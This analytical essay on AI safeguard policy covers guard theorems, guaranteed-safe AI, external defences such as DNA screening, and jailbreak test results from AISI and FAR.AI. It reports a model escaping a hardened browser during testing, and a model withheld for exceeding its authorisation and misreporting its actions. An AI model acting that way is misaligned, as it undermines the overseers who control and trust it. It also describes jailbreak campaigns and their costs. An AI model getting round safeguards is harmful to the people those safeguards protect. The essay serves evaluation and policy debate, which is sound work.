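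The computational proof is sounder but narrower than Yao suggests. It shows that checking a policy for perfect safety can be as hard as checking that a logical formula is true in every case, a problem with no known method that is always fast. The proof covers only error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of bits in the input. There are 2ᵐ possible inputs, so a rate that low allows no bad inputs at all.

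A standard of one failure in a billion lies outside the hard region that the proof covers when a system has 30 or more bits of input, because 2⁻ᵐ is then smaller than one in a billion. Yao wrongly claims that the standard falls within this region for any sufficiently complex system. For ordinary use, a tester could check the standard by random sampling, since about three billion independent trials without a failure would give 95% confidence that the system meets it, but random trials would not show how the system performs against an attacker.

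The remaining proofs rest on doubtful premises. One is that models can learn to avoid rare disasters only from real cases, but developers can write artificial ones, as Anthropic did for its classifiers. Another is that safety rules contain more information than any network can store, and the last is that making a model more capable generally makes it less safe. Yao asserts the last two without proof.

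Yao is still right that passing a finite set of tests doesn't prove a model is safe, and that averages can mislead when an attacker, or a capable AI system, is looking for the worst case.

### Perfection and usefulness

Amer and colleagues note that their theorem sets no lower limit on a guard's average error rate, since a guard can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them very rarely. Suppose a developer lists enough of a model's most common outputs to cover more than 99.9% of what it produces in ordinary use. A guard could pass the permitted outputs on the list and block everything else. It would let nothing forbidden through and would wrongly block less than 0.1% of the model's outputs. Such a guard exists for every policy, even an undecidable one. But if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can build the guard from any list it is given, so developers still have to find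 good guards by experiment.

The theorem therefore rules out perfect guards but not useful ones, which is a strong reply to the argument that undecidability makes filters pointless. It doesn't show that any existing filter is good enough, because attackers don't choose their outputs at random.

Suppose one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker, who gets something dangerous past the guard 5% of the time, and each success does €1 billion of damage. Successful attacks are then only one use in two million, which would hardly affect the average error rate, but the expected loss is still €500 per use. The attacker's success rate matters most, and none of these theorems gives that rate for a real product. The sound results also don't address durability, which matters most for open-weight models. Fine-tuning experiments are much better evidence on durability.

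These theorems do not make compliance with the Code of Practice impossible, because the Code does not require perfect safeguards. Amer and colleagues recommend writing policies on the assumption that guards will make errors. A policy should state what error rate is acceptable, for what kind of use and against which attacker, and who will review the mistakes. They also warn against assuming that extra blocking is safe, because a blocked answer might have contained a warning or remedy that someone needed.

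## The view that only guarantees would be enough

Some researchers think that no measured error rate is good enough when one failure could kill millions of people. They want developers of the most dangerous systems to prove a limit on the probability of harm before using them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for this view.

Dalrymple and colleagues object to testing mainly because testers can miss serious faults. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its safeguards within a day of release. Even a long run without failures is limited evidence. They conclude that a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely probably fails less than once per million miles. That is a little generous, since a car that fails exactly that often has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. The result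 also stops applying if conditions change, for example if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars.

They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. The rate is now below 0.4% per decade, and they attribute the drop to better theory. They still want developers to test their systems and use several layers of protection, but above some level of risk they would also require a quantitative guarantee.

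### A world model, a specification and a verifier

"Guaranteed safe AI" is their name for a family of methods with three parts.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. It needs to cover only what matters for safety in a particular use. Engineers can write one by hand for an aircraft controller. For more complicated systems, an AI model could learn one from data or write one as a program for experts to check.

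The world model should also include uncertainty about whether it is correct. Suppose a theory with a 90% chance of being right implies that an action is harmless, and a rival theory with a 10% chance implies a 1% risk of disaster. The average risk is 0.1%. If nobody can say how likely the rival theory is, a cautious developer would use the 1% figure. People are especially hard to predict, so developers can include everything people might do in the model and require the system to be safe in every case.

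The safety specification states which outcomes are unacceptable and how likely they are allowed to be. For an AI system that designs medicines, it might limit how toxic a proposed molecule can be. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally choose the acceptable level of risk through public deliberation.

The verifier checks the AI system, or each action it proposes, against the specification and the world model. Ideally it produces a proof that covers every possible input, but a proven upper limit on the probability of failure is also acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues rate verification methods from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at 1 and automated red-teaming at 4, and consider only 8 and above strong enough.

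Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier. A checker can be a few hundred lines of code, so people could let an AI system they don't trust search for the proof, and they would only have to rely on the checker.

### Example: a controller for an electricity grid

One example of a grid safety rule in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) is to always keep a certain number of minutes of backup power. A simplified case shows what proving that rule would involve.

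Suppose an AI system decides every five minutes how much electricity to sell from a large battery. The battery also protects a region against shortfalls, so the specification says that it must never hold less than 30 megawatt-hours (MWh). The world model makes two assumptions:

- The region never draws more than 60 megawatts from the battery to cover a shortfall, which is 5 MWh every five minutes.
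- A gas plant can start within ten minutes, after which it covers the whole shortfall and recharges the battery.

The verifier approves a sale only if it would leave at least 45 MWh in the battery. If the battery already holds less than that, the verifier blocks all sales and starts the gas plant, which runs until the battery is back above 45 MWh. With 60 MWh in the battery, the AI system could sell 12 MWh but not 20.

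After an approved sale, the region can use at most 5 MWh before the next decision, so at least 40 MWh remain. If the charge is then below 45 MWh, the plant starts, and the battery loses at most another 10 MWh in the meantime, which leaves at least 30 MWh. The same reasoning applies to every later decision, which proves that a battery that starts with 45 MWh or more never breaks the rule.

This guarantee holds however badly the AI system chooses its sales, because the verifier checks each one. This is an example of the exact monitoring of actions described earlier. It would be much harder to prove that a neural network in full control of a grid keeps the grid stable. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) explains that classical control theory works with explicit equations, so its safety methods don't transfer directly to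 systems that learn from data.

Suppose several wind farms disconnect at once and the shortfall reaches 120 megawatts, just after the AI system has sold 12 of its 60 MWh. The region uses 10 MWh before the next decision and another 20 while the gas plant starts. That leaves 18 MWh, enough for nine minutes at 120 megawatts. The proof's first assumption was false, although the proof itself contains no mistake.

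Dalrymple therefore wants operators to monitor continuously whether reality still matches the model. If a monitor had noticed the shortfall immediately, cancelled the sale and started the gas plant, the battery would still have held 40 MWh. But the same cold weather might increase demand and stop the plant from starting, in which case the backup plan would fail too.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this kind of doubt. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed chance of a year without a violation is only about 90%. Guaranteeing a risk below 1 in 10,000 a year, a standard they mention for nuclear power, would require an ε of about one in a billion. No grid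 has enough historical data to confirm such a low rate directly, so engineers would have to argue for it from what they know about the equipment.

### Bengio's system without goals

Most of the things people want from AI are harder to describe in equations than a battery. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would instead estimate the probability that an AI agent's proposed action would cause various harms. The action would go ahead only if the risk was within limits set by people. Scientist AI would be non-agentic, meaning that it would make predictions without pursuing goals of its own, so it should have no motive to help a dangerous agent.

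Dalrymple and colleagues accept such estimates as a weaker form of guarantee if the estimates are certain to approach the right answer as computation increases. But an operator who has to decide today can't tell from this how wrong the current estimate is.

The estimator must also be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, Bengio says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. This would avoid the weakness that Ball and colleagues exploited in filters with less computing power than the model they guard, but it would also make Scientist AI much more compute-intensive than a proof checker and much harder to inspect.

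It is also hard to ensure that a predictor has no goals. If a widely trusted system predicts a bank run, savers may panic and cause one. A system rewarded for accurate predictions might learn to make self-fulfilling ones. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded in 2025 to build Scientist AI, announced a paper with a mathematical framework for addressing such worries. A theorem could show that a certain kind of training gives a predictor no reason to manipulate people, but developers would still need evidence that the finished network meets the theorem's conditions.

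### A theorem about language models

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) prove a safety guarantee for chatbots in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. Their method, InferenceGuard, leaves the model's weights unchanged and guides which tokens it generates.

Each answer starts with a safety budget, which was 10 in the experiments. A separate model gives every token a harm score of zero or more, depending on how harmful the answer is becoming, and the method subtracts that score from the budget. If the budget runs out, the answer receives an infinite penalty. By the theorem, if the best possible way of choosing tokens has a finite expected penalty, it stays within the budget "almost surely", meaning with probability one. This is because even a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite penalty would make the expected penalty infinite.

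The software that Ji and colleagues ran is only an approximation. It uses a large finite penalty, checks a limited number of possible continuations, and relies on a small trained network to predict which of them will stay within the budget. On a standard set of test prompts, it kept 100% of answers within the budget for Beaver-7B-v3, a model that already had safety training. For Alpaca-7B, which had none, it kept 91.04% within the budget, so about one answer in eleven exceeded it despite the theorem.

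The guarantee also depends on how accurately the cost model scores outputs. If the cost model fails to detect a bomb recipe written in code, it assigns the recipe zero cost and the recipe counts as safe. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work, so the theorem does not guarantee safety under the adversarial pressure that the Code of Practice mentions. The theorem also includes no world model, so it covers what the chatbot writes but not what happens when someone acts on it.

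### Harms that the specification misses

A system can meet its specification and still do something terrible. The grid controller could keep its battery full by cutting off a town's electricity, if it had that power, because the specification covers only the battery. Engineers could add a rule against this, but a capable system might find another gap. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem and connect it with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

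They suggest several remedies. Developers can write stricter rules than safety requires, though this makes the system somewhat less useful. When they can't specify a system's parts, they can specify what the whole system must do. For example, it is very difficult to define mathematically what counts as recognising a pedestrian, but easier to require that a car not hit one. AI systems could help by looking for cases that a draft specification doesn't cover.

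Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that most approaches to AI safety require someone to formalise what the system should do. This is only partly convincing, because human reviewers can object to a harm that nobody wrote down, whereas a verifier will pass it. But regulators and the public can read a written specification and find its gaps before the system is in use.

### World models that are wrong

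The world may be too complicated to model accurately enough to guarantee safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research area, but notes that reliable simplifications of physical laws are still hard to construct.

Dalrymple and colleagues make three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker where knowledge is poor. For some uses, though, the guarantee might then be too weak to permit anything. The second is that an AI system able to carry out a complicated plan against humanity would have to predict the world well, so good world models must be possible. However, finding one plan that works requires less knowledge than covering everything that might go wrong, as a guarantee must. A model could also be accurate enough for an AI system to use but too complex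 for people to check.

Their third reply is the best. Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, but in a world model they are at least written down. In the grid example, an inspector could have questioned the 60-megawatt limit before the wind farms failed. A developer who relies on tests also assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones, but may never say so.

### Models with no fixed use

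The most serious objection for EU policy is that general-purpose models have no fixed use. The grid controller has one kind of action and one battery to protect, but a chatbot might help with a tax return, a chemistry lesson and a computer program within an hour, and the effects depend on what the user does next. If the world model allowed for everything users might do, the verifier would have to reject much of the material in an ordinary chemistry textbook, because someone could use it to cause harm.

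Dalrymple proposes using general-purpose models to build narrower systems, each with a guarantee for one setting. This could work well for power grids or medical devices, but it would give up the open-ended chatbots and agents that people use now. It would also do nothing about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

The Code of Practice nevertheless lists such guarantees among the examples in Measure 5.1, in the same words that Dalrymple and colleagues use, though no provider could yet give one for a general-purpose chatbot. Two of the paper's co-authors later took part in the EU's work, Bengio by helping to draft the Code and Abate by advising the AI Office.

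### Funded work

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), which set out the original plan, proposed building a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI agent act only within proven limits. Dalrymple hoped to demonstrate it in at least one valuable application, such as balancing an electricity grid, to persuade governments and companies to use the most advanced AI only with a gatekeeper of this kind.

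ARIA has since changed the plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly that training specialised ones no longer seemed worthwhile. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. It also cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical systems such as grids, although existing projects continue. Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026. It says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and warns that a complete proof for a neural network controlling a grid may not be achievable. One alternative is to train a second network to produce a certificate of stability, which is much easier to check than to find.

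The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects, which share £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. This is a more promising place to start, because programmers can often state exactly what software should do. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. The proofs took a lot of work, which AI might reduce.

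Bengio's approach has attracted more money. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany for researchers, computing equipment and an office in Berlin. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes the planned system as a babysitter for other AIs.

ARIA has moved away from trying to control how people use the most advanced models. It concluded that developers might openly release dangerous models whatever it did, and now hopes to make the software that society depends on harder to attack.

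## The view that the protection must lie outside the model

Some researchers would extend ARIA's new approach to most kinds of misuse, with email providers, DNA manufacturers, software companies and hospitals doing much of the defending. Others want developers to limit who can use a model, or not release it at all, if nobody has shown that its safeguards work. The two approaches complement each other, because restricting or withholding a model gives everyone else time to prepare.

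### What a model can't know about a request

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that a model usually lacks the information it would need to prevent misuse. Its main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text of the email is harmless. It might mention a real project and an urgent deadline, and the attacker doesn't need a jailbreak to get a model to write it. Because the model never sees the link or attachment, it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

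Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put defences where attacks arrive. Against phishing, they would use email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which also stop phishing emails written by people. They want red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They doubt that developers would do this well, because a developer that built a complete hacking operation around its own model would have to admit that it was knowingly selling a tool for attackers.

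Other industries already assess safety in context. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, while those working on frontier models typically study dangers without considering any specific use.

The phishing argument is convincing, but it doesn't apply everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for material such as sexual images of children, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Their biological example is also dated. They wrote that information on creating pathogens was easy to find online and that the hard parts were getting materials and working in a laboratory. Since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers have added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices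 make biological weapons. A model that guides a beginner through repeated failed experiments also has much more context than one that writes a single email, as does an agent that writes the email, builds the attachment and sends both.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket rules either way are unhelpful. This position is more sensible, and Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly close to it. They don't call safety training useless, and they accept that a provider can often recognise misuse by reviewing the hundreds of requests an account has made.

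### Adapting society to what models can do

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) generalises the idea. Most safeguards change what models can do or who can get them, whereas adaptation takes both as given and tries to reduce the resulting harm, as flood defences do for climate change.

They divide adaptation into three kinds, illustrated here with an attack on a city's power supply. Avoidance makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt, for example through international agreements to prosecute the attackers. Defence tries to make the attack fail, for example by using AI to find and patch flaws in the grid's software. Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack, for example with backup generators in hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid.

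The main argument for this view is that controlling models will become less practical as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. A government that wanted to control every model above a fixed level of ability would eventually have to supervise very small companies, and perhaps individuals. Adapting society to the risks also keeps useful knowledge available, since developers have less reason to stop students from learning virology if society can cope with a pathogen.

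The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the ability to withstand and recover from such shocks "societal resilience". For biological attacks, its examples include networks that detect outbreaks early and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics. For cyberattacks, they include cutting off infected parts of a network and restoring data from offline backups. Many of these measures would be worth having anyway, because they also help against natural epidemics and ordinary criminals.

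### DNA screening

Someone with a design for a pathogen still has to make it, which often means ordering synthetic DNA from a company. The company can compare the order with sequences known to be dangerous and check who the customer is. Jailbreaking a model doesn't help an attacker pass these checks, because they are the same whether the design came from a chatbot, a biology model or a textbook. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) recommends mandatory screening as a particularly effective defence.

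According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024), experts first recommended screening all DNA synthesis orders in 2006, but the problem was still unsolved 18 years later. Members of an industry consortium voluntarily screened an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis, but an attacker can look for a supplier in the other 20%. The paper proposes an automated system that uses cryptography to check an order without revealing the customer's design or the list of hazards. Laboratories with a legitimate need for dangerous DNA would have certificates.

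AI also makes screening harder. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that screening has relied largely on similarity to known hazards, while AI design tools can produce a very different sequence with the same harmful function. Screeners could respond by predicting the shape of the protein a sequence encodes and comparing it with those of known harmful proteins. Laboratories can also increasingly make DNA on benchtop machines, so some of it is never ordered from a company. Screening systems therefore need testing by determined attackers as much as chatbot classifiers do.

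### Slow defences and permanent harm

Even the supporters of resilience have little proof that it works against AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are not. In biosecurity, the report cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

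Funding these defences is another problem. The UK's AI Security Institute awarded grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes this money will support. Everyone benefits a little from better defences, so no single company has much reason to pay for them. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should bear some of the cost because they profit from the models, but see no legal tool that would make them do so.

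Remedies also don't work for every harm. A bank can refund stolen money and a hospital can restore its records, but nobody can undo the deaths from an epidemic. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after they were widely understood, and warn that some AI risks could cause permanent damage even if they go unchecked only briefly. The case for restricting a model until defences are ready is much stronger for such harms, because learning from experience is a poor strategy when the first incident might be an engineered pandemic.

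### What experts think developers should do

Withholding a model is one of many measures a developer could take. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts to rate 27 such measures. The experts said how far they agreed that each would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, serious threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and harmful discrimination. These risks come from the AI Act and differ from the four compulsory risks that the Code of Practice later adopted.

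Uuk and colleagues single out eight measures. For each one, the table gives the range, across risks, in the share of experts who agreed that it would work.

| Measure | Agreement across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside review of how the company tests its models | 63–83% |
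| Independent audits of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Risk committees, internal auditors and similar structures | 59–79% |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

The experts' opinions of filtering varied most from risk to risk, and their opinions of whistleblower protection varied least. When they chose the ten measures that would work best together, almost two-thirds included independent audits. They generally preferred outside scrutiny to leaving decisions with the developer. For every risk, a majority supported limits that force a halt, but incident reporting had more support.

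The survey measures opinion, so if 91% of experts agree that incident reporting would reduce a risk, that doesn't show how much it would reduce the risk, or whether it would at all. Uuk and colleagues also told participants to make the generous assumption that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. Only a quarter of those invited completed the survey, and just 7.9% of respondents worked in industry. Since all 27 measures were for AI providers, the results can't show whether DNA screening or better backups would do more good than these measures.

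### Restricted and withheld models in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but initially limited its use for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with plans to extend access to more defenders. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was OpenAI's first to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI would not name them.

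This gives defenders a head start. During testing, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the people who maintain the software. But outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI chose its testers well. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the choice, because cyber defence is, according to Fortune, an important source of revenue for the company. The restriction also relies partly on ordinary safeguards, because other customers can use Astra with refusals and classifiers that block the most dangerous requests. A good enough jailbreak could give an attacker some of the access the testers have.

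Withholding a whole model avoids that weakness. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to persist with difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less readily than earlier models.

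It is unclear how long the model will stay unreleased. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called the decision a delay, while KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI would not release the model. The KBC report also says that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model earlier in the year because it was too good at finding dormant software bugs, then released a version several months later. It quotes Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, who welcomed OpenAI's decision but wanted government-approved regulators to also check developers' safety work.

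### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in 2023, matched levels of capability with the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company once committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor describes the change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses. Shapero (2026) reports in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders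 who followed the policy closely thought Anthropic had broken its word.

Anthropic is right that a pause by one company may achieve little, but every other developer can use the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. OpenAI had already made a similar reservation in April 2025, when, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr, it said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It promised to admit this publicly and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

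The Code of Practice makes no such exception for competition. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed it, so each has made commitments to the EU that its own policies don't fully match.

### Rivals, open weights and a common limit

A restriction is most useful while nobody else offers the same capability. In December 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2, an open-weight model that it claimed could compete with the leading American ones. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety tests for dangerous capabilities in the model's documentation. Transformer thought V3.2 was unlikely to be dangerous, but warned that if a later model were, nobody could withdraw it. Such releases also strengthen the argument that American companies might as well cut corners on safety.

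Leading open-weight models are less than a year behind, so a restriction may give defenders only a few months. Suppose defenders get a new cyber capability nine months before an open-weight model matches it. A browser company can fix a flaw and send out an update within weeks, but nine months may not be enough to replace a hospital scanner that runs on software its manufacturer no longer supports. The history of DNA screening suggests that some defences would take far longer.

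An agreement between developers could buy more time. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. One measure would be perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify what developers would have to achieve before going further or who would check.

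Perplexity would also be an awkward basis for a rule. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains that laboratories use different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. It adds that training after pre-training can make a model more capable without changing its measured perplexity. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki expects new abilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they would be. Developers would need other tests to learn which dangers a given limit prevented.

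Some people would keep the most advanced models inside the companies that build them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that staff at both companies were debating this in November, and that some wanted to stop training new models altogether. Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from misusing it, unless someone steals the weights. It doesn't protect anyone from what the model does during training or testing, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

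## Whether safeguards hold against people who try to defeat them

Tests from 2025 and 2026 largely show that expert attackers need more and more time to get past the safeguards on models people reach through a provider's service, but still succeed. The first result is what we would expect if developers can make layered safeguards good enough, and the second is what we would expect if no safeguard can be fully robust. Open-weight models are a separate case, because an attacker can remove every safeguard that isn't in the weights.

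### AISI's tests of closed models

The most useful independent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. It sells no AI products, but it relies on companies' voluntary cooperation for much of this work.

AISI's testers are specialists who pose as attackers and try to get answers that break the company's rules. They record how long an expert must work to find a universal jailbreak. An attack counts as successful only if it works on a range of harmful requests and produces answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. This rules out attacks that get past the filters but make the model's answers much less accurate.

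AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. The report also compares the effort needed to jailbreak two unnamed leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, to get help with biological misuse. An expert jailbroke the first in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to invent a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

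AISI credits the improvement to extra layers, including better refusal training, real-time monitoring of conversations (its example is Anthropic's classifiers) and faster repair of known jailbreaks. This is good evidence for the engineering view, but it comes from one pair of systems, and seven hours is only one working day for one expert.

These times measure how long it takes to make a model comply, not how much danger follows. AISI points out that an answer may break the rules and still be wrong or too difficult for a beginner to use. But some of its other experiments suggest that the help can be real. People without a scientific background who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

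### Why some systems hold out longer

AISI found almost no relationship between models' capability, as measured by a difficult science test, and how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concludes that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them.

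Work on safeguards goes mainly into a few subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's results, Davies (2025) said it took about five hours to get help with biological misuse and 10 minutes to get other harmful content. A classifier trained to recognise pathogen research does little to block requests for help with fraud or hacking. AISI also found that a system answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

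Among the Code of Practice's four compulsory risks, safeguards are probably strongest for biological weapons. AISI suggests that a subject is easier to safeguard when it has few legitimate uses, because a provider can block more requests without annoying customers. By that reasoning, manipulation should be among the hardest, since a persuasive message for a health campaign may look much like one for disinformation. A seven-hour result for biology is therefore very little evidence that a provider's safeguards against manipulation work.

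### Results from 2026

In 2026 AISI tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April. The Decoder reports that the testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, so the test doesn't show how well the final safeguards worked.

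Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for subjects other than biology, which suggests that OpenAI had strengthened its cyber safeguards. The comparison is rough because the systems and requests were different.

Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, an attacker mainly needs computing power and access to the model. Similarly, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) reports that attackers who adapt to a published defence can generally get past it.

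### Four models under the same attacks

AISI mostly withholds the names of the systems it compares, but FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, published a ranking with names in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

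The researchers drew on more than 60 publicly documented techniques to run 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. The results below come from the accompanying press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
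|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Expert guidance made attacks on the weaker models much more likely to succeed. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. An attacker interested only in cyberattacks could have found a universal jailbreak for about $24. Some of the attacks used material that anyone could find on public forums and code sites in about 15 minutes.

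The $14,200 figure is a lower limit based on how much FAR.AI searched without success, so a longer failed search would have produced a higher number. It also assumes an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools and has little skill of their own. FAR.AI deliberately left out some attacks it knew about, and it warns that its ranking is "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

The warning was justified. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had resisted every attack in FAR.AI's test. Passing a test of known techniques is valuable because most attackers will start with those, but it doesn't show that a model will resist new ones.

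FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known type, against which other developers already use working defences. This is not very surprising, since the test consisted of known techniques. The finding still counts heavily against Grok and Gemini, because their developers could have stopped many of these attacks with methods that competitors were already using. The argument that perfect safeguards are impossible therefore doesn't excuse them.

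### What outside testers found in GPT-6 Astra

Companies also report outside tests in their system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks at release. The card for GPT-6 Astra is especially relevant because of the model's cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI, four private red-teaming organisations tried to jailbreak the model, combining human expertise with automated attacks. The testers had more access than an ordinary customer, including feedback on which stage of the safeguards blocked each attempt.

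A jailbreak qualified only if it got the model to do things that OpenAI's policies forbid and left the model capable enough for this to matter. None of the four organisations found one that qualified.

This is a better result than any system had achieved in AISI's published tests, but it is weaker evidence because OpenAI chose the testers, set the conditions for success and reported the outcome. OpenAI doesn't name the organisations or say how many hours they worked, so outsiders can't compare the result with AISI's seven hours.

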